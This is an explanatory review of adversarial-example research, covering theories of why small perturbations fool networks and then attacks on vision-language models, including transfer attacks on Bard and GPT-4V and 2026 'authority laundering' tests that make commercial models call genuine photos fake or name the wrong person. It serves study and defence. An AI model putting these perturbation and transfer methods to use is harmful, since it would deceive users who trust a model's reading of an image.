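5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

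In one version, the team chose the target classes at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat became a "deer". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animal photographs into nine classes, with an L2 budget of 3. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
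|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with shifted labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The shifted version is the harder test because the visible content is misleading. A network that learned from what people can see would label every ordinary cat a deer and get almost every image wrong. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned to recognise deer partly from the perturbations the attack added to pictures of cats. If those perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned anything about real deer from them.

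The team also tried to remove the non-robust features. They used a network that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial examples made against itself. Starting from a random training image, they changed the pixels until this network's last-layer activations matched those for another image, and gave the result the other image's label. An ordinary network trained on these new images classified 21.9% of test images correctly under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 0%, and adversarial training gave 70.9%. Changing only the data made a network somewhat more robust, so the network's design and training method can't be the only causes of its vulnerability to attack.

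On this account, perturbations transfer because networks trained on similar images learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. Five designs is a small sample, but a reply to the paper soon provided better evidence.

### Bugs as well as features

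The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack might also add faint traces of robust features. To test this, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new classifier on the random-label images using only those features. It reached 23.5% accuracy, well above chance, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the result for Restricted ImageNet.) The same test on the shifted-label images gave only 6.8%, so the lower score of 43.7% for those images is more trustworthy.

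Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace briefly trained a network to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy. A trained network's mistakes evidently carry information about what it has learned. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this is the same effect. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and another network can learn that association from the wrong label and use it to help recognize real frogs.

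*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) described perturbations that rarely transfer to other networks. Each step of the attack moved an image towards the target class for one network while keeping the correct label for ten others. At a budget of 8/255, these images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, about as often as PGD. But they produced the target label on a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

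Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A network trained on PGD images got 23.7% of ordinary test images right, while one trained on the new images got 2.5%. The second network had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) welcomed the result, because the perturbations that did not transfer also gave a new network nothing useful to learn. The result also weakens Wallace's explanation, because the original network gave both sets of images the wrong labels, yet a new network learned something useful from only one set.

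Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no fragile patterns in the data. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to alter its answer for almost every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network. The fragility came from overfitting, much as Tanay and Griffin had described for their half-black images.

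Engstrom and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can also be bugs, and said they had never meant to blame the dataset alone. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because an accurate network would still learn useful patterns that small changes to the input can disrupt.

The definition of a non-robust feature remains a weak point. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that gives the same values on all real images. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition also covers a useful robust pattern combined with a useless fragile one. They answer that such combinations can't explain the shifted-label result, because the attack would flip only the useless part and the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

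### Other kinds of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features help a network that learns without labels. They tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in missing patches; and diffusion, which trains it to remove noise.

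They matched activations, as in the robust-image experiment, rather than using the mislabelled images. An ordinary network produced the "non-robust" images and an adversarially trained one produced the "robust" images. They trained a network on each set, fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings, and tested the classifier on ordinary photographs. They report the score as a fraction of what the same method achieves with the original images.

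On CIFAR-10, the non-robust images scored 0.433 under contrastive learning and 0.307 under the worst method, while the robust images scored at least 0.791 under every method. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The non-robust images scored 0.645 there with labels, 0.141 under diffusion and 0.074 under contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns in the non-robust images are shortcuts for one kind of training and should not be called real features.

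The test may be somewhat harsh, because each non-robust image still mostly shows the random photograph it started from, which has nothing to do with its label. Without labels, nothing in training favors the faint pattern over the obvious content. The results also don't contradict the 2019 finding, since the patterns do help networks that train with labels, and Li and colleagues use a stricter meaning of "useful".

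Their results on transfer matter more for multimodal models. Adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. CLIP's training is also contrastive, although it pairs images with captions. An ordinary ImageNet classifier may therefore be a poor surrogate for CLIP.

Li and colleagues also found that training on the "robust" images protected networks less than it had seemed to. They used AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks, to test networks trained on such images, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0.23% under the worst of the four kinds of training.

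### Features that share dimensions

The account based on superposition looks inside the network. It assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If feature j is present with strength aⱼ and has direction vⱼ, the activations are

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means that the network stores more than d features and can still roughly recover each one, so some of the directions must overlap. If the directions have length 1, reading off feature j gives

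vⱼ·h = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ) over all other features i

The added sum, called interference, stays small on ordinary inputs because most features are absent from any one image. An attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that ordinary images never produce. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) had already suggested a link with adversarial examples.

For example, suppose a network must identify the largest of four features, x₁ to x₄, but has only two dimensions to store them in. It assigns them the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), in that order. The activations are h = (x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄), and the score for each class is the dot product of h with that class's direction. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), h is (1, 0) and the scores are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the network correctly outputs class 1.

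To make it answer "class 2", an attacker needs x₂ − x₄ to exceed x₁ − x₃. All four inputs affect this comparison equally, so the cheapest attack changes each by the same amount:

| Feature | Clean input | Change | Altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The L2 norm of the change is 0.5. The activations are now (0.5, 0.5), so classes 1 and 2 tie, and a slightly larger change flips the answer. But feature 1 is still by far the largest, at 0.75, so this is a true adversarial example. Half of the effect comes from features 3 and 4, which don't affect whether feature 1 is larger than feature 2. If inputs can't go below zero, the attacker has to leave feature 4 unchanged and needs a change with norm 0.58, but the result is the same.

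With four dimensions, each feature gets its own direction and the scores equal the inputs. The smallest change that ties the network's scores for classes 1 and 2 has an L2 norm of 0.71 and moves the input to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), where the true answer is also a tie. Any larger change that makes the network output "class 2" also makes feature 2 the largest, so the output is correct and no adversarial example exists.

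### Tests on toy networks

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this task. The label is the class with the most evidence in the input, so a program can recompute the true class after any change, whereas a person has to judge the true class of an altered photograph.

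For a linear network that multiplies the input by a matrix W and scores each class with a vector w, they prove that the best L2 perturbation for moving class j's input towards class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

In the example above, this gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), the pattern in the table. They then ran PGD on trained networks and compared the perturbations it found with the formula's. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0.

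The match is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula and PGD should agree in any linear network, with or without superposition. The formula is the input gradient of the gap between two scores, and PGD follows input gradients. Varying the number of dimensions is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 11.1% with four.

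The team also varied which features tended to occur together in the training data. When features were independent, networks that started from different random weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When each feature tended to occur with one partner, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the features in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Rotating an arrangement makes no difference, because the formula depends only on the angles between directions.

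Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a different toy network, which compresses 100 features into 20 units and tries to reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the network stores. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where the features lay in opposite pairs, like those in the worked example. Changing how rare the features are also changes the test inputs, so Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse, applying adversarial training with the data held fixed. The networks then stored fewer features. In one pair of networks, interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training.

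In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi draws on both accounts to propose that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. Elimadi used the same toy network but multiplied 30 of the features by 6 to make them strong and 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of these levels.

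The result is tidy partly because of how Elimadi built the data. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. The attacker could completely erase or fake any weak feature, so storing one could hardly help. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features. In real images, non-robust features are ones that help to predict a label, and nobody has yet listed them or checked whether a robust network drops them.

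### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and other sets of small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how the perturbation changed each class's score. They compared these changes with predictions based only on the overlaps between the class vectors, leaving out the original class and the class the network switched to. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car, for example, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions for the 10 classes, and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 dimensions to 100.

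Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. Each class score is the product of a class vector and the activations, so any attack on the scores must reflect how the class vectors overlap. When they hardly overlap, there is little left to predict. More importantly, widening the layer did not make the network robust. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with 2 dimensions and 13.8% with 10, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Overlap in the last layer shaped the perturbations, but removing most of it left the network about as easy to fool. The experiment did not control earlier layers, which may still store features in superposition.

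The shared arrangement also disappeared when the team started from a stronger model, a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images. This model classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. On the superposition account, such models should share fewer attacks, at least those that depend on this layer, but the team tested transfer only in the toy networks.

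Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they studied existing ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other cause. But activations that vary in fewer directions, for whatever reason, would probably also be easier to reconstruct. In another test, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage of the network, while FGSM images activated only 1.02 times as many.

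### How the explanations compare

| | Linear account | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a small change matters | Tiny effects add up over many pixels | It reverses a faint pattern that predicts the label | It activates features that overlap with others |
| Why perturbations transfer | Networks resemble the same linear classifier | Networks learn the same patterns from the data | Networks arrange their features alike |
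| What should help | Less linear networks | Training that discourages fragile patterns | Separate directions for features |

The three accounts are largely compatible. The toy network in the worked example is linear, and its best attack is a gradient step made up of many small changes, as in the 2014 argument. Superposition helps explain why the network has the weights that determine this gradient. The data may also contain fragile patterns that a network stores in overlapping directions, which is roughly Elimadi's view.

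Even the mislabelled images do not clearly distinguish between the last two explanations. Gorton and Lewis offer the interpretation, which they did not test, that a new network can learn from perturbations because they contain combinations of features that are actually useful. In the worked example, the attack does raise feature 2 itself, which is a small but real sign of class 2.

The accounts differ more clearly in their predictions about transfer. If networks trained on the same task all came to resemble one linear classifier, attacks should have transferred between the toy networks with independent features. These networks were linear, did the same task and got over 95% of inputs right, yet only 5% of attacks transferred. Under both later accounts, the training data should affect transfer. But Li and colleagues found poor transfer between networks trained on the same images by different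 methods, so the training data alone can't determine whether attacks transfer. Different training methods might arrange the same features differently, which would fit the superposition account, but nobody has measured this.

The accounts also disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on the images and how much the attacker may change them. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and fragile in one that doesn't. If so, adding dimensions should make a network more robust even if the data stay the same. It did in the toy networks, but not in the vision transformers.

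Weight decay should also help distinguish the explanations. In the linear models of 2013, more weight decay forced attackers to make larger changes. Stevinson and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced the number of dimensions a vision transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and raised the correlation between predicted and actual attacks from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities, but these figures describe the form of the attacks and don't measure how often they succeed.

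Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, since compressing the features was enough to make the toy networks vulnerable. They say they haven't shown it to be necessary, and there are counterexamples to the idea that it is. The 2014 logistic regression model had no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet FGSM fooled it on nearly every digit, though the perturbations allowed were large. Nakkiran's black and white images differ in only one useful feature, brightness, and the overfitted network was still easy to fool. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause in real networks, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that.

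All of these networks are small. The toy networks have between 2 and 30 hidden dimensions, and the vision transformers have roughly 30 million weights and take images of 32 or 64 pixels on a side. Stevinson and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine a public CLIP model on 10,000 pairs of clean and altered images. They present this as a feasibility check, and it doesn't measure how much of CLIP's weakness comes from interference.

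## From class labels to image embeddings

A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker needs a different goal. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* that if an attack makes one correct description less likely, the model may simply give another. An attacker can instead choose a wrong sentence and make the whole model more likely to write it, or ignore the output text and change the embedding that the image encoder passes on.

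### Moving an embedding

Let f(x) be the embedding that an encoder computes for image x, and let t be the embedding of the attacker's target, which can be a caption or another picture. The attacker looks for the perturbation r that gives the highest cosine similarity

S(x + r) = cos(f(x + r), t)

without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The budget works as it does for classifiers, and only the quantity being maximised is new.

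Suppose a photograph and its correct caption both have the embedding (1, 0), and the target caption has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). All three embeddings have length 1, so the photograph's cosine similarity to the target is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If a perturbation moves the photograph's embedding to (0.8, 0.6), its similarity to the target rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while its similarity to the correct caption falls from 1 to 0.8. CLIP multiplies these similarities by a learned factor capped at 100. At that cap, it would rate the target caption about nine million times as probable as the correct one. The perturbation turns the photograph's embedding by 37 degrees, but the target caption becomes the closer match after about 27 degrees, halfway between the two captions.

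To find such a perturbation, the attacker needs the input gradient of S. If e is the image's embedding scaled to length 1, S rises fastest when the embedding moves in the direction t − S·e. At the start of the example, this direction is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). It is at right angles to the current embedding because changing an embedding's length doesn't affect the cosine. Backpropagation through the encoder then gives the gradient of S with respect to each pixel. FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM work as before, with S in place of the classifier's loss. For example, FGSM's single step becomes r = ε sign(∇S(x)).

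None of these attacks requires a list of classes. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote the momentum update for a general loss function. They extended this update into the common-weakness attack, which they used on image classifiers, object detectors and Google's chatbot Bard.

Untargeted attacks on embeddings must start from a slightly altered image, as PGD usually does anyway. These attacks lower the cosine similarity between the altered image's embedding and the original's. If they started from the original image, the similarity would be 1, its maximum, so the gradient would be zero. FGSM would then leave the image unchanged, and MI-FGSM, which divides by the gradient's length, would have to divide by zero. The same problem arises with squared distance between embeddings, which Dong and colleagues used in the Bard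 study.

### A caption or a picture as the target

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared the two kinds of target. They assigned each photograph from ImageNet a random caption as its target. One attack used PGD to move the photograph's embedding towards the caption's. The other used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make a picture from the caption, then moved the photograph's embedding towards the picture's. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

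On a version of CLIP that the attacker had full access to, the caption attack looked far better than the picture attack. The unaltered photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 to their target captions, and the generated pictures of the targets had 0.313. The picture attack raised the photographs' average to 0.302, about the same as the generated pictures. The caption attack raised it to 0.570, so CLIP rated the altered photographs as much better matches for the captions than pictures of what the captions describe.

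But the picture attack transferred better to all six vision-language models in the study. Zhao and colleagues think the caption attack overfits the surrogate, which is also the 2017 momentum paper's explanation for I-FGSM's poor transfer. A score of 0.570 is far outside the range CLIP gives to genuine pairs, so the perturbation probably depends on peculiarities of that one model. Embeddings computed from real pictures are a more realistic target.

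Later attacks mostly use images as targets and compare the altered image with them in more detail. Jia and colleagues point out that a single summary embedding leaves out much of what the image patches contain. Their attack raises the cosine similarity of the summary embeddings, but it also groups the patch embeddings into clusters and matches these to the target image's clusters. It does this for several encoders at once, including some trained only on images.

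### Encoder attacks and whole-model attacks

| | Attack on the encoder | Attack on the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The image's embedding | The probability of a sentence |
| Weights needed for the gradient | The image encoder, plus a text encoder if the target is a caption | The image encoder, connecting layer and language model |
| User's question | Not needed | The attacker has to assume one |
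| Control over the answer | What the picture seems to show | The exact words |

A whole-model attack lowers the model's ordinary training loss, with the attacker's chosen sentence in place of the correct answer. Each step has to pass through the language model, so the attack takes a lot of compute. An encoder attack takes much less, and Zhao and colleagues needed less than a second per image on one graphics card.

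An encoder attack may also affect every system that uses the encoder. *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that perturbations aimed only at an encoder's output also disrupted classification, image retrieval and segmentation (marking out the objects in an image). If the target's encoder is private, an attacker has to compute the perturbation on surrogates, which are public encoders for an encoder attack and complete public vision-language models for a whole-model attack.

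### Full access to an open model

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) measured how much damage an attacker can do with access to all of a model's weights. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open 9-billion-parameter model that combines a CLIP encoder with a language model. They were concerned about honest users who give a chatbot an image that someone else has tampered with, so they kept the changes almost invisible by limiting them to one or four brightness levels out of 255.

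The untargeted attack lowered the probability of one reference caption per image. Schlarmann and Hein scored the model's captions with CIDEr, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with human-written ones. The best captioning model at the time scored 155, and human captions shuffled between images scored about 3. On 1,000 photographs, a budget of one level cut OpenFlamingo's score from 84.0 to 9.6, and four levels cut it to 1.7. A one-level budget also cut its accuracy on a set of questions about images from 34.7% to 1.9%.

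Dong and colleagues' worry about alternative descriptions therefore doesn't seem to matter much for an attacker with full access. CIDEr compares each caption with several human-written ones, so the score should have stayed high if the model had switched to another correct description. When an attack makes one correct caption very unlikely, it probably also disrupts the information that other correct captions depend on.

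In the targeted attack, the researchers tried to make the model write a sentence they had chosen. With 500 steps and a budget of one level, it wrote "Please reset your password" for 52% of the images, but a longer false claim about vaccine side effects for only 4%. With a budget of four levels, the success rates were 100% and 84%. More steps also helped. In a separate test on 100 images with the one-level budget, the success rate rose from zero after 10 steps to 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Making a model's description worse is therefore much easier than making it write a chosen sentence, but an attacker with full access can do both using changes that people would hardly notice.

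### Transfer between open models

Zhao and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the attacker computes a targeted perturbation on public encoders and tries it on other models. They asked each model what the image showed, then used CLIP text encoders to measure how similar its answer was to the target caption. The last column of the table shows the results when the attacker also queries the attacked model. At each step, the attacker sends it 100 randomly altered copies of the image and estimates the gradient from how the answers change.

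| Model | No attack | Caption as target | Picture as target | Picture, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Answers that have nothing to do with the target already score about 0.4, so only the increase over the first column matters. Transfer worked very well on BLIP and UniDiffuser, but the team also lists BLIP among its surrogates, so the result for that model may not be pure transfer. On LLaVA and Img2Prompt the attack had almost no effect without queries. (The caption results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical for all five text encoders used in the scoring, so one set is probably a copying error.)

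The two largest models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, both use the language model Vicuna-13B, yet the picture attack raised MiniGPT-4's score by 0.105 and LLaVA's by only 0.012. The language model can't explain that gap. The difference could come from the encoders, the layers that connect them to Vicuna, or the later training, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

### Google's Bard

In September 2023, Dong and colleagues, who had developed MI-FGSM, tested whether adversarial images transferred to Bard, a commercial chatbot. Using 100 photographs from the 2017 competition, they compared an encoder attack with a whole-model attack, each computed on three public models with a budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong, and ignored mistakes about colours, numbers or the background.

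The encoder attack succeeded on 22 of the 100 images, in one case making Bard describe a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face. The whole-model attack succeeded on 10. Bard made no such mistakes on the unaltered photographs. The attacks that worked with "Describe this image" also worked when the team reworded the request.

Dong and colleagues suggest that the encoder attack did better because image encoders resemble one another, while Bard's language model was probably much larger than the open ones. This is plausible, but the attacks also differed in other ways. The encoder attack was untargeted, so it could push the embedding in any direction, while the whole-model attack had to aim for a particular sentence. The two attacks also used different sets of surrogate models. The encoder attack might therefore have done better even if language models were as similar to one another as encoders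 are.

The team tried the 100 images from the encoder attack on three other chatbots:

| Chatbot | Main object wrong, unaltered images (%) | Main object wrong, altered images (%) | Altered images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0 | 22 | 5 |
| Bing Chat | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| GPT-4V | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| ERNIE Bot | 4 | 86 | 0 |

The attack succeeded almost twice as often on GPT-4V as on Bing Chat, partly because the two services handled unclear images differently. Bing Chat rejected 30 of the 100 images because it detected noise in them, and it got 26 of the remaining 70 wrong, or 37%. Dong and colleagues note that GPT-4V gave vague descriptions of altered images instead of rejecting them. All four systems are now outdated, and later attacks have had much higher success rates on commercial models.

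### Why perturbations transfer between encoders

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that transfer depends heavily on the models involved. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for an attack to transfer. The perturbation must first change the output of the target's encoder, even if that encoder differs from the surrogate in patch size or training data. The change must then persist through the connecting layer and the language model, and alter the answer.

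To study the first condition, they mapped which patches of an image mattered most to different models. They took the top 20% of patches from each of two maps and divided the number of patches in both selections by the number in at least one. Identical maps would score 1. Two random selections would score about 0.11, because they would share 4% of the patches and together cover 36%.

The CLIP encoder with 14-pixel patches scored 0.156 against SigLIP, and the one with 16-pixel patches scored 0.095. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models rely on inconsistent visual evidence, so a perturbation concentrated on the regions important to the surrogate may miss those important to the target. The result is starker than they present it, because the second pair of maps agreed no better than random selections would.

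The result for LLaVA complicates this explanation. LLaVA's map scored only 0.112 against the map of the 14-pixel CLIP encoder, again no better than chance, although LLaVA uses an encoder of this type. Yet attacks computed on that encoder fooled LLaVA more often than they fooled models with other encoders. So attacks can transfer even when the maps don't agree. An attack such as PGD changes nearly every pixel, so it can alter the patches the target relies on even if the surrogate relies little on them.

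For the second condition, the team hid parts of each image and checked how many of the important words remained in the model's caption. Hiding random patches did only moderate damage, which suggests that several patches carry the same information about an object and the language model can manage with those that remain. Many more of the important words disappeared when the team hid the same number of patches but chose those that CLIP associates most strongly with a caption of the image. The map of those patches also agreed better with LLaVA's, at 0.223. An older encoder attack, VT-Attack, reached only 41% of the most relevant patches, and Zhang and colleagues observed that it often altered only part of an object. If an attack disturbs only half of a dog, the other half may still be enough for the model to write "dog".

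Their own attack, GDA, concentrates the perturbation on the image patches related to the caption. They used surrogate models to compute perturbations for GDA and several earlier attacks, then had another model judge whether the resulting captions of 1,000 photographs were wrong. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein | 28.4 | 26.8 | 23.0 |
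| Dong and colleagues (Bard study) | 38.4 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| VT-Attack | 46.0 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
| GDA | 55.4 | 39.0 | 41.2 |

The attack from the Bard study beat Schlarmann and Hein's by 10 points on LLaVA, but the two were about equal on the other models. This fits the idea that encoder attacks have an advantage mainly when the target's encoder resembles the surrogate's. GDA did best everywhere, though its lead may not come entirely from choosing better regions. It keeps the average change per pixel at 8/255, but its formula allows larger changes in the chosen regions and smaller ones elsewhere. The earlier attacks could not do this under a strict L-infinity limit.

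The success rates also overstate how wrong the captions were. Measured with one version of CLIP, the average similarity between LLaVA's captions and the original photographs fell only from 0.299 to 0.283 under GDA. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.142 for unrelated images and captions with the same version. If the 55.4% of captions counted as successes had been unrelated to the photographs, the average would have dropped to about 0.21, so most of those captions must still have described part of the image correctly.

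Using more surrogate encoders also seemed to help, as it does with classifiers. Dong and colleagues tested 20 images on Bard and fooled it on at most one image with a single encoder, two or three with a pair, and four with all three. These numbers are too small to rank the encoders.

### Audio and video

The embedding objective also works for inputs other than images. If an attacker can compute gradients through an audio encoder, the same steps apply to the list of numbers that makes up a recording. For video, the attacker can treat all the frames as one long list, which contains about 1.2 million values for eight colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels.

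There is much less evidence for sound and video than for still images. Zhao and colleagues, Schlarmann and Hein, and the Bard team tested only still images. Schlarmann and Hein mention other work from 2023 that attacked multimodal models through both images and audio. Those attacks could control a model's output, but they put no limit on the size of the changes, so users would have noticed them. The attacks were therefore not adversarial examples in the narrow sense.

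A suitable budget is also harder to define for these inputs. A faint hiss may be obvious in a silent passage but inaudible under music, so applying the same limit to every value in a recording would poorly reflect what people hear. In video, a pattern that is invisible in a single frame might flicker if it changes between frames. A model may also process only some of the frames, and an attacker who doesn't know which ones would have to perturb them all.

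## Tests on commercial multimodal models

The 2023 study of Bard measured how often the chatbot misidentified the main object in a picture. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, published in May 2026 by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich, examines what such mistakes could lead people to believe. People now ask Grok whether a photograph on the social network X is genuine, or ask ChatGPT which of two products to buy. These users assume that the model interprets the picture as they do. If an attacker has altered the picture, the model may give an answer that would be sensible for a different picture, and the user then mistakes the attacker's claim for the honest judgement of a trusted system. The team calls this "authority laundering".

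The researchers deliberately used old techniques to find the minimum that an attacker could achieve. They ran PGD on several public CLIP models at once to move each image's embedding towards the target's, randomly varying the image during the process. Most of the attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### The perception oracle

Before computing any perturbation, the team asks what an attacker could do with complete control over the model's perception. This imaginary attacker, the "perception oracle", picks one image for people to see and a different image or concept for the model to perceive. Sometimes the attacker also picks the question. The model's answer then matches what it perceives.

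An attack has to meet two conditions at once:

- The model's answer must serve the attacker's aim, for example by calling a genuine photograph fake.
- Whoever looks at the conversation must take it for what the attacker wants, which is usually an ordinary exchange about an ordinary picture.

Suppose an attacker wants Grok to spread a rumour that Elon Musk has died. The attacker uses an image that people read as a headline about a billionaire's death but Grok interprets as a photograph of Musk. If the question is "who died today?", the attack fails, because a picture of Musk is not evidence that he died and Grok can check the news. If the question is only "who is it?", Grok correctly identifies Musk in the photograph, and readers take the answer as confirmation that he is the billionaire in the headline.

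Real perturbations only approximate the oracle, so they can't achieve anything the oracle can't. The attacker's main task is therefore to find a picture, target and question that together make an honest answer harmful.

### Photographs, faces and medicines

In the first large test, the team altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The target text was "fake news". The team asked each model five times whether each picture was authentic, for a total of 40 runs per model, and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers.

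The second test used photographs of ten public figures. The team altered each photograph nine times, once to target each of the other nine people, and asked the models who was in the picture. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decline to identify people, so the team left them out.

| Model | Events judged fake (%) | Chosen person named (%) | True person not named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100 | – | – |
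| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 54.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 35.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 48.9 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 22.2 | 84.4 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the attack fooled every model except Claude Opus 4.6 in most cases, but they report that it fooled Qwen 3.6 Plus in 19 of 40 runs, slightly less than half. For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the wrong verdict at least once.

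Some of the "fake" verdicts in the first column may be reactions to visible noise in the images and have little to do with the target text. ChatGPT described the altered moon landing photograph as "appears altered / synthetic", which was correct. In another test, the team showed three models a portrait next to its altered version. The models identified the two as different people, but they correctly picked out the altered one from its visible noise. Testing the unaltered photographs, and the same photographs with unrelated noise of equal strength, would show whether the noise caused the verdicts, but the study reports neither test.

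The face test doesn't have this problem, since noise alone would not lead a model to name one particular person out of nine. It also confirms that making a model miss the right answer is much easier than making it give a chosen wrong one. Success depended heavily on the budget, and at 4/255 the models almost never named the chosen person. Swaps between people of the same gender worked better than others, though the team warns that its groups were too small for firm conclusions.

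Web search may not correct such mistakes. When the team altered a photograph of Donald Trump to match Musk, Google's reverse image search also returned results about Musk.

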